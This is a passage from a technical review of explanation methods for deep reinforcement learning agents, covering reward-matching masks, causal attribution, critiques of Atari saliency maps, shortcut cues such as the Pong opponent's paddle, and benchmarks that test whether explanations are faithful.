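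$$\tilde r_t = -D(r_t, r'_t), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t] - \alpha \lVert m_t \rVert_1$$

$D$ is the distance between the two rewards, so $\tilde r_t$ is at most zero. The last term penalises large masks, as in SSINet. Training maximises $J$ with PPO, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. PPO backpropagates derivatives of the action probabilities through the frozen policy to the mask, but it uses only the numerical value of the reward. $D$ doesn't depend on which reward is larger, so a mask that raises the agent's reward scores as badly as one that lowers it by the same amount.

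Each episode of this new task lasts a single step, after which the environment resets. In longer episodes, a slightly different steering angle would change many pixels in the next camera image, and after a few steps the masked and unmasked agents would be in different places. Comparing their rewards step by step would then be misleading. The method also requires the rewards for two different actions taken from the same situation, which can be obtained in a simulator but not on a real road.

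The multi-step version compares discounted rewards over $K$ steps:

$$\tilde r_t^K = -D\left(\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i},\; \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i r'_{t+i}\right)$$

In the second sum, the agent chooses only its first action from the masked image and sees full images after that. This resembles SVERL's definition of an outcome, which also hides information at one point and then lets the original policy continue. In the Duckietown driving simulator with $K = 10$, the masks highlighted much the same lane markings as the one-step masks, but further down the road.

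The one-step version has a weakness in games where rewards are rare. Yang and colleagues found that only 1.36% of steps in Pong and 4.37% in Breakout had a nonzero reward. In Breakout, the player scores when the ball hits a brick, well after the paddle move that sent it there. At most steps, moving the paddle either way earns the same immediate reward, so an empty mask would match it perfectly. The one-step objective therefore gives little reason to highlight the ball or the paddle at most steps. It can't fully account for the Atari maps that highlight both, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the method copes with rare rewards.

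### Nearly equal scores on Atari

Yang and colleagues compared the methods by the average return of policies that received only the masked screens.

| Game | RL-in-RL | SSINet | Blur saliency | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2802 | 2755 | 1741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2561 | 2357 | 1830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

RL-in-RL scored 1.7% higher than SSINet in Enduro, 8.7% higher in Seaquest and slightly lower in Space Invaders. These are averages over five random seeds, and the table gives no measure of spread. TSCI, which also uses action matching, did better than RL-in-RL in Enduro and worse in Seaquest. Neither approach is consistently better, although a measure based on return should, if anything, favour a method trained to preserve reward, such as RL-in-RL. Yang and colleagues describe RL-in-RL and SSINet as comparable on this test and say they did not aim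 to beat every action-matching method.

### Removing lines from the road

The clearest difference between the methods appeared in Duckietown, where the agent controls its speed and steering. It earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right side of the lane, and loses reward for hitting obstacles or driving on the grass. SSINet's masks highlighted the white line on each side of the road and the yellow line in the middle. RL-in-RL's masks highlighted only the right white line, except when the left white line was the only one in view.

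To find out which lines mattered, Yang and colleagues removed lines from the simulated road and ran the frozen agent over 100 random seeds.

| Line removed | Effect on the agent's return |
|---|---|
| Middle yellow | Little change |
| Left white | Slight drop |
| Right white | Sharp drop |

Removing the lines gives good evidence about how each affects return. Any altered road is unfamiliar to the agent, but removing the yellow line did little harm, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the sharp drop in return when the right line was missing. The lane's width is constant, so the right line's position is enough to work out where the other lines are, which fits this result.

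Yang and colleagues then trained a new agent on a road without the yellow line and explained its decisions by action matching. The mask still highlighted the line. They argue that this agent's decisions "obviously" have nothing to do with the line, so action matching must have highlighted an irrelevant feature.

Another experiment tested whether the training algorithm was responsible for the yellow line in the masks. It kept RL-in-RL's reinforcement learning but rewarded the mask network for matching actions instead of rewards. The yellow line appeared again, so the choice of target caused it, not the training algorithm.

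### Does the agent respond to the yellow line?

These tests do not show that the yellow line is irrelevant. Return is an indirect measure of what an agent does, as Yang and colleagues' own steering example shows. If the agent steers by 0.12 with the yellow line and 0.15 without it, and both angles keep the car in its lane, the return will hardly change, even though the line is a but-for cause of the exact steering angle.

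A network can respond to something absent from its training, so the agent trained without the yellow line may not provide the stronger evidence it seems to. A part of the network that detects white lines by their contrast with the dark road might also respond to a yellow one. Training on roads without yellow lines neither encourages nor suppresses this response.

Atari agents often react to unfamiliar features. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) tested a trained Breakout agent on versions of the game with visual changes, such as added green lines or a rectangle. The agent scored 3 points or fewer. It scored highly again when another network translated the screens back to their usual appearance, so it could still play, but the added shapes had disrupted its actions. The green lines sometimes hid part of the ball, which may explain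 some of the failure in that version, but the rectangle changed only a few pixels.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested several kinds of agent on modified versions of 17 Atari games. Some changes affected only the appearance of objects, while others simplified the rules. Every kind of agent scored worse overall on the modified games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) found that three types of agent, trained only on the standard games, lost different amounts of performance when the games changed. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular agent responds to a particular new feature.

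Another of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the original Duckietown agent did respond to the yellow line. They compared the agent's actions on full and masked images over 500 steps. The actions differed more when the road had no yellow line, and less when it had two extra ones. Yang and colleagues explain that the line helps the agent to locate itself and so to take the same action. The mask network is penalized for every pixel it keeps, so it benefits from keeping the line only if the frozen policy acts differently when the line is visible. Their explanation therefore implies that the line affects the agent's actions, at least on masked images.

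The highlight on the yellow line for the agent trained without it has two possible explanations. If the mask network was trained on images that included the line, it probably kept the line because doing so brought the agent's actions closer to the originals. If the mask network was not trained on such images either, it may have treated yellow lines like white ones, and the highlight would be the mask network's error.

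A more direct test would be to give the frozen agent the same camera image with and without the yellow line and compare the steering angles. If the angles differ, action matching correctly identified the line as affecting the action. Its map would be wrong only as a list of what the agent needs to earn its reward.

Yang and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They say features found by action matching help people predict what the agent will do, while features found by reward matching are more like a "safety boundary" that guarantees its performance. They suggest using the two together.

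Reward matching can miss features that determine an agent's action. At the junction with two equally long routes, either turn earns the same return, so the best mask under reward matching is empty, even though the sign determined which way the vehicle turned. The empty mask is complete as an explanation of the return but fails coverage completeness as an explanation of the action.

A reward-matching explanation also depends on the environment. Changing Duckietown's rewards to require driving on the left could change the mask, even for the same frozen network. Because the mask reflects both the policy and its task, finding out what the network computes requires examining its actions.

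### How a past state affects a later action

All the explanations above start from a single observation. But the present observation partly results from earlier actions, so an event several steps ago can influence what the agent does now. TSCI, which learns from recordings, cannot trace such influences.

*Causal explanation for reinforcement learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a causal model of both the agent and its environment. The user supplies a diagram of which variables affect which others, and the method learns the strength and form of each connection from recordings of the agent. Connections run between features at the same moment, from features to the action, and from one time step to the next.

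To score a feature, the method computes the random influences that must have been present to produce the recorded events. It holds these fixed, changes the feature by a small amount $\delta$, and recalculates everything that depends on it. The score is the size of the resulting change in the action, divided by $\delta$. To extend the calculation to later actions, the method joins copies of the model end to end, one for each time step.

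An invented example, based on one of their test problems, shows how the effects combine. A policy waters a crop according to the crop's weight $C$ and the humidity $H$:

$$I_t = 0.6\,C_t - 0.18\,H_t$$

Each extra unit of humidity also raises the crop's weight by 0.3 that day, and 90% of this gain remains the next day. Raising today's humidity by one unit has a direct effect of −0.18 on today's watering and an indirect effect of $0.3 \times 0.6 = +0.18$ through the crop's weight. The total effect on today's watering is zero, but tomorrow's watering rises by $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.162$.

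A saliency map of today's observation would show humidity's direct effect but miss its influence on tomorrow. Wang and colleagues' method would find the later influence but give humidity a score of zero for today's action, even though the policy uses humidity. A feature that the network uses can therefore have a total effect of zero, just as it can have a Shapley value of zero when its contributions cancel out.

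They can also credit a feature that the network ignores. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a car accelerates as hard as possible and then brakes to stop at a fixed point. Its policy depends only on $D$, the distance to the end. The method gives the same peak score of 0.502 to $D$ and to $X$, the distance from the start. Wang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because moving the car further along the road changes the distance remaining, which changes the action.

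That is correct as a claim about moving the car. But if an experimenter changed only the value of $X$ in the policy's input, the action would stay the same. The result also depends on the direction of the arrow in the diagram. $X$ and $D$ describe the same position, measured from opposite ends of the road. If the user had drawn the arrow from $D$ to $X$ instead, $X$ would have scored zero.

Wang and colleagues traced influences on the agent's fourth action in a simplified game of Blackjack. Changing the player's total or the dealer's visible card had about the same effect regardless of which earlier step was changed, because the change carried through to the final hand in the same way. Earlier actions had less influence the further back they were.

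These Blackjack scores measure changes in the action value $Q$, not in the action itself. Wang and colleagues used $Q$ because a small change to the player's total often left the choice between drawing and stopping unchanged, which made the action-based score zero. But they warn that a feature can affect $Q$ without affecting the decision. For example, crop pests may reduce the expected harvest by the same amount however much the agent waters. They recommend using the action-based score by default and the $Q$-based score as a supplement.

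The method depends on the user's diagram being right, and errors in the learned connections carry over into the scores. The link from features to actions is also learned, so the scores describe a copy of the policy that may differ from the original. Wang and colleagues also say the method may struggle with images, where thousands of pixels interact in complex ways. It therefore suits policies with a few named variables better than it suits Atari agents.

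### Explaining returns by disturbing actions

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (ICLR 2026), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) study the return, asking why a policy succeeds in some episodes and fails in others. They let the trained agent choose each action, add a small random shift before the action takes effect, and record the whole episode. Because the shifts are random, the researchers can estimate their causal effects on the return.

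An episode contains hundreds of states, actions and rewards, which is too many for a readable explanation. Kekić and colleagues condense them with a causal model reduction, which replaces a large causal model with a small one that responds to interventions in nearly the same way. Their small model has two variables. $Y$ is the total reward, and $Z$ is a single number that summarises the states and actions:

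$$Z = \tau(\text{states, actions}), \qquad J = \omega(\text{shifts}), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \text{constant} + \text{noise}$$

$J$ is the change to $Z$ that corresponds to the shifts in the actions. Training adjusts $\tau$, $\omega$ and the small model until shifting $Z$ by $J$ in the small model predicts values of $Z$ and $Y$ similar to those obtained by running an episode with the shifted actions and then summarising it. To keep $\tau$ readable, Kekić and colleagues build it as a sum of contributions from each variable at each time step, which they display as a heat map.

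They prove that if a perfect match exists, it is unique apart from the scale and starting point of $Z$, provided that the original system meets certain conditions. One is that random noise adds to each variable instead of interacting with it. The proof does not guarantee that a perfect match exists for a real control task. In tests on ten artificial systems, training recovered the known answers.

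The method found faults in two policies trained to swing a pendulum upright. One policy got a higher return when swinging clockwise from the lower right than anticlockwise from the lower left, although the task is symmetrical. The other sometimes let the pendulum tip over at the top and then swung it through a full circle to recover. The map of $\omega$ showed that a harder push in the negative direction late in the episode would raise the return. That push would have stopped the pendulum from tipping over.

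In a simulation of a robot playing table tennis, the method linked low returns to swinging the arm forward too early. It also found that balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

These explanations cover performance over whole episodes, not individual decisions. Kekić and colleagues shift only the actions, so the weight that $\tau$ gives to a state does not measure the effect of changing what the policy sees. A ball that bounces near the net may lower the return because it is hard for any robot to reach, even if the policy tracks it perfectly. The method also needs further work for image inputs, and a different kind of disturbance for agents with discrete actions. To find out whether the robot swings early because it misjudges the ball's speed, someone would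 still have to change the speed in the robot's observations and see whether the timing of the swing changed.

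## From a saliency map to a claim about the agent

A skilled Breakout player can knock out a column of bricks and send the ball through this tunnel, where it bounces along the top of the wall and scores repeatedly. If a saliency map of a trained agent is bright around a tunnel, altering those pixels changes the network's output. A viewer who concludes that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels is going well beyond what the map shows, because the network might be responding only to dark pixels at one place on the screen. A map of one output at one moment also can't show aiming, which is a pattern across many actions.

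In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted how often researchers draw such conclusions and tested three of their own by experiment.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" reviewed 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, blur, object or attention saliency maps. Eleven of them used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents.

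| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims backed by an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims were based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the bright regions. Several came from Greydanus and colleagues, whose Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After the shot, the brightness moved from the agent's paddle to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent and had overfitted to it. This may well be true, but they did not report testing the agent against a different opponent.

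Annasamy and Sycara (2019) ran two of the three experiments, changing the game to see how the agent would respond. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, their agent kept shooting from the left even after they inverted the ship formation that had made this a good strategy.

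Some claims are hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no observation could disprove a claim about "misunderstanding". A narrower claim could be tested, such as that the agent fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same position.

To make claims testable, they recommend a template:

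> {Set of concepts} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

The Breakout claim then becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Nobody can observe the learned representation directly, but an experimenter can check its consequences. If the network recognises tunnels as such, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

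### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game keeps an internal state, such as the positions of the objects and the score, and draws each screen from it. Saliency methods usually edit the screen after it is drawn. Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by how much they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding noise that people cannot see |
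| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Unchanged | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

In causal inference, a "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter. The same edit can fall into different classes depending on the claim. Shifting the wall of bricks sideways preserves the tunnel, so it suits a claim about tunnels, but it would be a fat-hand intervention for a claim about the distance between the paddle and the tunnel.

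They ran their experiments in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the internal state. The game then draws the altered screen as usual, which avoids blurred patches and half-erased objects. The screen may still be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, if an agent always opened its tunnels on the right during training, it may never have seen one on the left.

### The tunnel in Breakout

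The Breakout agent's saliency map was bright around a tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so saliency that appears when a tunnel forms is poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

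The experiment doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured saliency and not where the ball went. These maps could come from an agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on the right, or from one that aimed equally well at both sides but whose output happened to be more sensitive on the right. Someone could test this by starting many games with tunnels in different places and comparing how often the ball reaches each tunnel with how often it hits the same spot in a solid wall.

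### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player must cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps of a trained agent were often as bright on the displayed score as on the player. Atrey and colleagues hypothesized from this that the agent used the score to guide its route. They altered the displayed score in four ways, ran 50 games for each, and recorded the agent's reward and the saliency of the score over 1,000 steps.

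All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both measured against the unaltered game.

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
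| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and reduced at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The text of the paper reports that only one of the object-map correlations is statistically significant, but in the full results all of them are except the fixed score's. This discrepancy matters little, because the p-values match what one would get by treating the 1,000 steps as independent observations, which they are not. The researchers also set saliency to zero after an agent died, so early deaths lowered both reward and saliency and could have produced some of the correlation.

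Changing only the score display changed how well the agent played, so the score was a cause of its actions, and the result does not show that the map was wrong to highlight it. The result also gives some support to the hypothesis that the score guided the agent's route. But the map did not show how the agent used the score, or how badly a given change to the display would disrupt the agent's play.

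Suppose an agent turns left at a junction when the score is even and right when it is odd. Hiding the score might change the agent's output by the same amount in both cases. The saliency map would then highlight the score equally brightly, even though adding one point would make the agent turn the other way.

### Nearby enemies in Amidar

In the third case, enemies near the player appeared brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. They report that distance and saliency were not correlated in the recorded frames and that moving the enemies had almost no effect.

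Their tables support the second finding better than the first. In the blur maps, each of the five enemies was brighter when it was closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. These correlations are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of them and was weak for the fifth, at −0.126. Distance and brightness may therefore have varied together because both depended on something else, such as the part of the board the player had reached. But the intervention had less data for four of the enemies, because they were salient less often, so it could have missed a small effect.

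As in Breakout, the experiment tested the saliency map, not the agent's behaviour. An agent could avoid nearby enemies without their saliency rising steadily as they approached. If it simply turned back once an enemy came within a certain distance, the enemy's saliency would change suddenly instead.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, useful for suggesting hypotheses that other experiments must then test.

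### A reply from the makers of TSCI

Shi and colleagues call this conclusion contentious. They object that the proposed tests do not work for recurrent agents. They also argue that the tests favor agreement with human inspection, whereas attribution should find the regions the model relies on, even if people expect different ones.

The objection about recurrent agents limits where the method applies but does not affect its results, since all three case studies used feedforward agents. Atrey and colleagues acknowledged that repeated interventions would not work well on an agent with a memory. An experimenter might get around this by restoring the agent's memory before each intervention.

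The argument about human expectations is stronger against the Breakout test. A network need not divide the screen into the objects that people name, so saliency that fails to follow the tunnel may accurately describe a network that does not represent tunnels. The claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels would still be wrong in that case.

It is a weaker answer to the Amidar result, where the comparison did not depend on what anyone thought the agent should look at. When the display changed, the agent's performance changed but the saliency stayed nearly the same. A defender of saliency maps could reply that the maps correctly identified the score as something the model relied on. This is a fair defence if a map is meant only to show where the input matters. It does not justify the explanations in the survey, most of which describe how an agent uses what it sees. TSCI's masks could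 have the same limitation, because a mask that keeps the score display may keep it whatever number is showing.

### A Pong agent that follows the other paddle

The built-in opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation above 99% between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore learn where to put its own paddle by following the opponent's. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had hinted at this earlier. In its custom version of Pong, agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

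Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut in an agent they had built to be readable. The agent extracts objects from the screen, computes relations between them, and chooses actions with a decision tree. At one moment in Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

They then tested ordinary deep agents by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Yet saliency maps of these agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were attending to everything a good player would need.

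The maps did highlight the cue that mattered, the opponent's paddle. The likely mistake is to infer from the bright ball that the agent could follow the ball without using the opponent's paddle. Hiding the opponent showed that this network could not play well with only the ball and its own paddle visible. Separate scores for the three objects could not have revealed this. Hiding the ball while leaving the opponent visible would help show how much the ball contributed.

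Hiding the opponent also makes the screen unlike those in training, so the missing paddle itself could cause part of the collapse. Blüml and colleagues describe another variation that reduces this problem by editing the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Every object stays visible, and the ball moves as usual. Performance still drops, as one would expect if the agent were following the wrong object.

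The agent learns the shortcut in training, but the game does not require it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their readable agent's inputs and retrained it, it learned to play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent.

Agents can also learn to pursue a stand-in for their goal. *HackAtari* (2024) compares the Pong case with CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

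Blüml and colleagues compared agents with people on 15 altered Atari games to find out whether such failures just reflect harder games. The people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They did better on the altered version of 13 games. IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best with the changes overall, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15. The changes had mostly made the games easier, so difficulty does not explain the agents' failures. But a drop in score does not identify the cue responsible, because an agent might have relied on a feature that changed or might respond erratically to any unfamiliar screen. The evidence for a particular shortcut is stronger in Pong because the researchers knew which two objects moved together and separated their movements.

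### ReCCoVER's alternative environments

Whether a cue is spurious depends on its relation to the task, not its relation to the action. The opponent's paddle causes the Pong agent's movements, so a faithful map should highlight it. But measuring how strongly the policy responds to the paddle cannot show that following it will fail against a different opponent. To show that, researchers have to test the agent in a game where the correlation it relies on is broken.

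Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, automate part of this search for policies with named features. They call an agent's reliance on a correlation that may not hold everywhere "causal confusion". Their method has four steps:

1. It selects critical states, where the state value is at least as high as in any state the agent could reach next. These are often moments just before a large reward.
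2. It trains a network that can act as several policies, each of which uses a different subset of the features.
3. From each critical state, it creates alternative environments by setting one feature to a new value. It keeps only unfamiliar combinations. At the threshold used in the tests, this means states that appeared at most once in the agent's recorded play.
4. It runs the original policy and the subset policies for a few steps in each alternative environment. If the original fails and a policy that ignores some feature does much better, it reports causal confusion.

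The comparison in the last step matters because changing a feature may make the task impossible. If so, every policy will fail, so the original policy's failure isn't evidence that it relied on spurious cues.

In one test, a car follows another vehicle towards a traffic light. Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately trained a confused policy by randomising the colour of the light, so the policy learned to copy the vehicle ahead. In the other test, a taxi delivers passengers, and a description of each passenger usually predicts the destination. The researchers randomised the destination during training, so the confused policy relied on the description.

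| Task | Policy | Critical states | States flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Confused | 16 | 4 |
| Taxi | Corrected | 16 | 0 |
| Traffic | Confused | 2 | 1 |
| Traffic | Corrected | 1 | 0 |

In the taxi task, the method flagged the four states where the taxi was at a destination and about to drop off its passenger. It did not flag the states where the taxi was about to pick someone up, because the destination does not matter yet. In the traffic task, it flagged the moment when the light was red but the vehicle ahead drove on. The confused policy followed that vehicle through the light, while a policy that ignored the other vehicle's action stopped.

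The useful set of features can therefore change from one moment to the next. The car should ignore what the vehicle ahead is doing while the light is red, but when the light is green, the car must check whether that vehicle has moved.

The tests were easy because the researchers had planted each spurious cue and knew what to look for. They also limited the search to four subsets of features in the taxi task and three in the traffic task. A person still had to inspect the flagged cases and decide which part of the state space they represented.

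The corrected policies are weaker evidence than they appear from the zeros in the table. Gajcin and Dusparic retrained each policy on the features that the method recommended, but they trained the corrected traffic policy among vehicles that sometimes ran red lights. The confused policy had failed in that situation, so training in it may explain the improvement just as well as the change of features does.

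### Saliency over the course of training

Later work has used saliency maps to predict behaviour and then tested the predictions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* responds to the finding that experiments backed only 7% of claims. Its method adds up the saliency within each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averages the results over a fixed set of 50 screens. Repeating this during training shows how each object's share changes. Because the screens stay the same, any change must come from the network's weights.

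The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. Early in training, saliency shifted in all the agents from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, but stayed near 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

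This difference predicted which agents a change to the bricks would harm. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. DQN and QR-DQN also relied more on the bricks according to three other saliency methods.

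The recolouring test could have contradicted the maps, so it is better evidence than an explanation devised after looking at them. But it compares only two families of algorithms, and some other difference between them might explain both the saliency and the fragility. It also does not show what the value-learning agents used the bricks for.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls, only one of which affected the reward. The worthless ball still had some saliency for the agents. When they could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one with more saliency, but they sometimes played the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

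The method has trouble with relations between objects. Someone must define the objects in advance, and distances and speeds are harder to label than paddles and balls. In ordinary Pong, the profile could give the share of saliency on each paddle, but it would have no entry for the distance between them, which the readable agent's decision tree used.

### Causal graphs over named variables

Another approach replaces pixels with variables that people already understand. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains trained agents with graphs whose arrows stand for estimated causal effects. In the strategy game MicroRTS, an expert chooses the variables, which are the numbers of each side's units and buildings, such as workers and barracks.

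The method learns the graph from recordings of the agent. For each pair of variables, it fits a model that predicts the change in one from the value of the other, controlling for the rest. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. A global graph summarises many games, and a local graph estimates the effects in a particular situation.

In one situation, the local graph linked more blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. This suggested a strategy of building barracks to produce ranged units, and in the following steps a blue ranged unit did destroy a red heavy unit. The graph is easier to turn into a testable claim than a bright patch on a saliency map, because each arrow specifies a variable to change and an expected result. Zhang and colleagues tested another arrow by simulating the production of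 more blue heavy units, one of which destroyed a red heavy unit. A single success is weak support, since heavy units are meant to attack enemy units.

To measure how well the graphs match the agents, they predicted each action from the variables with arrows pointing to it.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
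| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL was more accurate than the simpler models in three of the four environments, but the causal graph may not be the reason. CausalXRL predicts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, which is more flexible than using a linear model or a single tree. The comparison also covers only the recorded situations in which the graph had an arrow pointing to the action.

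Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. They were right in 8 of 8 cases with the local graphs, and in 4 of 8 with SHAP scores and the ability to look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the sample was small.

They describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not as attempts to recover the agent's internal reasoning. The arrows are causal only if the chosen variables include everything that affects both ends of an arrow, which recordings cannot guarantee. Accurate predictions don't show that an arrow is causal either. In Atari Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together so closely that a graph could predict the agent's moves about equally well with an arrow from either one. Telling these two possibilities apart required freezing the paddle or making it invisible.

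## Faithful, convincing or useful: what the tests measure

Evaluations of explanations often mix up three qualities. Faithfulness is agreement with what the policy computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Usefulness is how much it helps someone with a particular task, such as predicting an action or choosing the better of two agents. If a Pong agent's saliency map is bright around the ball, it matches what a good player would watch and may help a viewer guess the agent's next move, but neither fact shows that the network follows the ball.

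| Quality | Typical tests | How an explanation can pass and still fail elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Randomise the network's weights, plant a known cue, uncover the highlighted pixels | It correctly marks a scatter of pixels that nobody can interpret |
| Plausibility | Compare the map with experts' choices or human gaze, ask for ratings | It marks what a good player would watch, whatever the network uses |
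| Usefulness | Ask people to predict actions or compare agents | It hints at the right answer without describing the network |

The chess studies of SARFA, for example, measured agreement with experts and the number of puzzles solved, which are tests of plausibility and usefulness.

### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of this for image classifiers in 2018, and Huber and colleagues applied it to five perturbation methods on Atari agents. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and drew a new map after each layer. They then compared each new map with the original by the ranking of the pixels, the local structure of the image, and the direction of its edges. Pairs of randomly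 generated maps, which provide a baseline for unrelated maps, had an average similarity below 0.04 on all three measures.

Most methods passed when tested on 1,000 screens from each of four games. Blur saliency did badly at the output layer because of its scoring formula. LIME divides the screen into patches and estimates each patch's influence by blacking out different combinations. The edges in its maps stayed much the same even when the weights were random. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME uses the same patches, with the same borders, each time. High similarity between maps can therefore come from how a method draws them.

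Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave its highest scores to the least influential pixels would also produce a very different map after randomisation. Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that do not work at all.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a method more strictly if they already know one cause of an agent's decisions, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. The random hints in the control agents' frames were a useful check, because a method that highlights any unusual dots would have marked the hints for both kinds of agent. Greydanus and colleagues report a clear difference between the maps but give no measure of it.

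The same design could test coverage completeness if researchers planted two copies of the hint. An agent might learn to act on either copy alone, and a complete map would then have to show both.

### Uncovering the highlighted pixels

Most agents have no planted cue, so benchmarks use the network's own output as the standard. In Huber and colleagues' uncovering test, each step revealed another 84 pixels (about 1.2% of the screen), starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the output for the chosen action rises quickly, the area under its curve is large, and the top-scoring pixels carry much of the information behind that output.

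They measured both the action value $Q$, divided by its value on the full screen, and the action's advantage over the state value. They hid the screen with either black or random pixels. The table gives the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man. Occlusion covers one square patch at a time with a single colour, and RISE averages the results of many random masks.

| Method | Q, black | Q, random pixels | Advantage, black | Advantage, random pixels |
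|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur saliency | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Randomly generated map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

No method is best in every column. Occlusion does best for $Q$ when the test covers the screen with black, but worse than a random map when the test covers it with random pixels. When Huber and colleagues computed the occlusion maps with grey patches instead of black ones, the area for random pixels rose to 2.98, while the results for black fell to about the level of a random map. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether the method and the test hide pixels in the same way, even though the researchers had tuned each method's settings to do well on all four versions of the test.

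The figure of 3.08 also casts doubt on the test itself. The full screen counts as 1, so the network gave the partly hidden screens, on average, about three times the value it gave the real one. These screens were very different from those it was trained on, so a high value may be weak evidence of which pixels matter in normal play.

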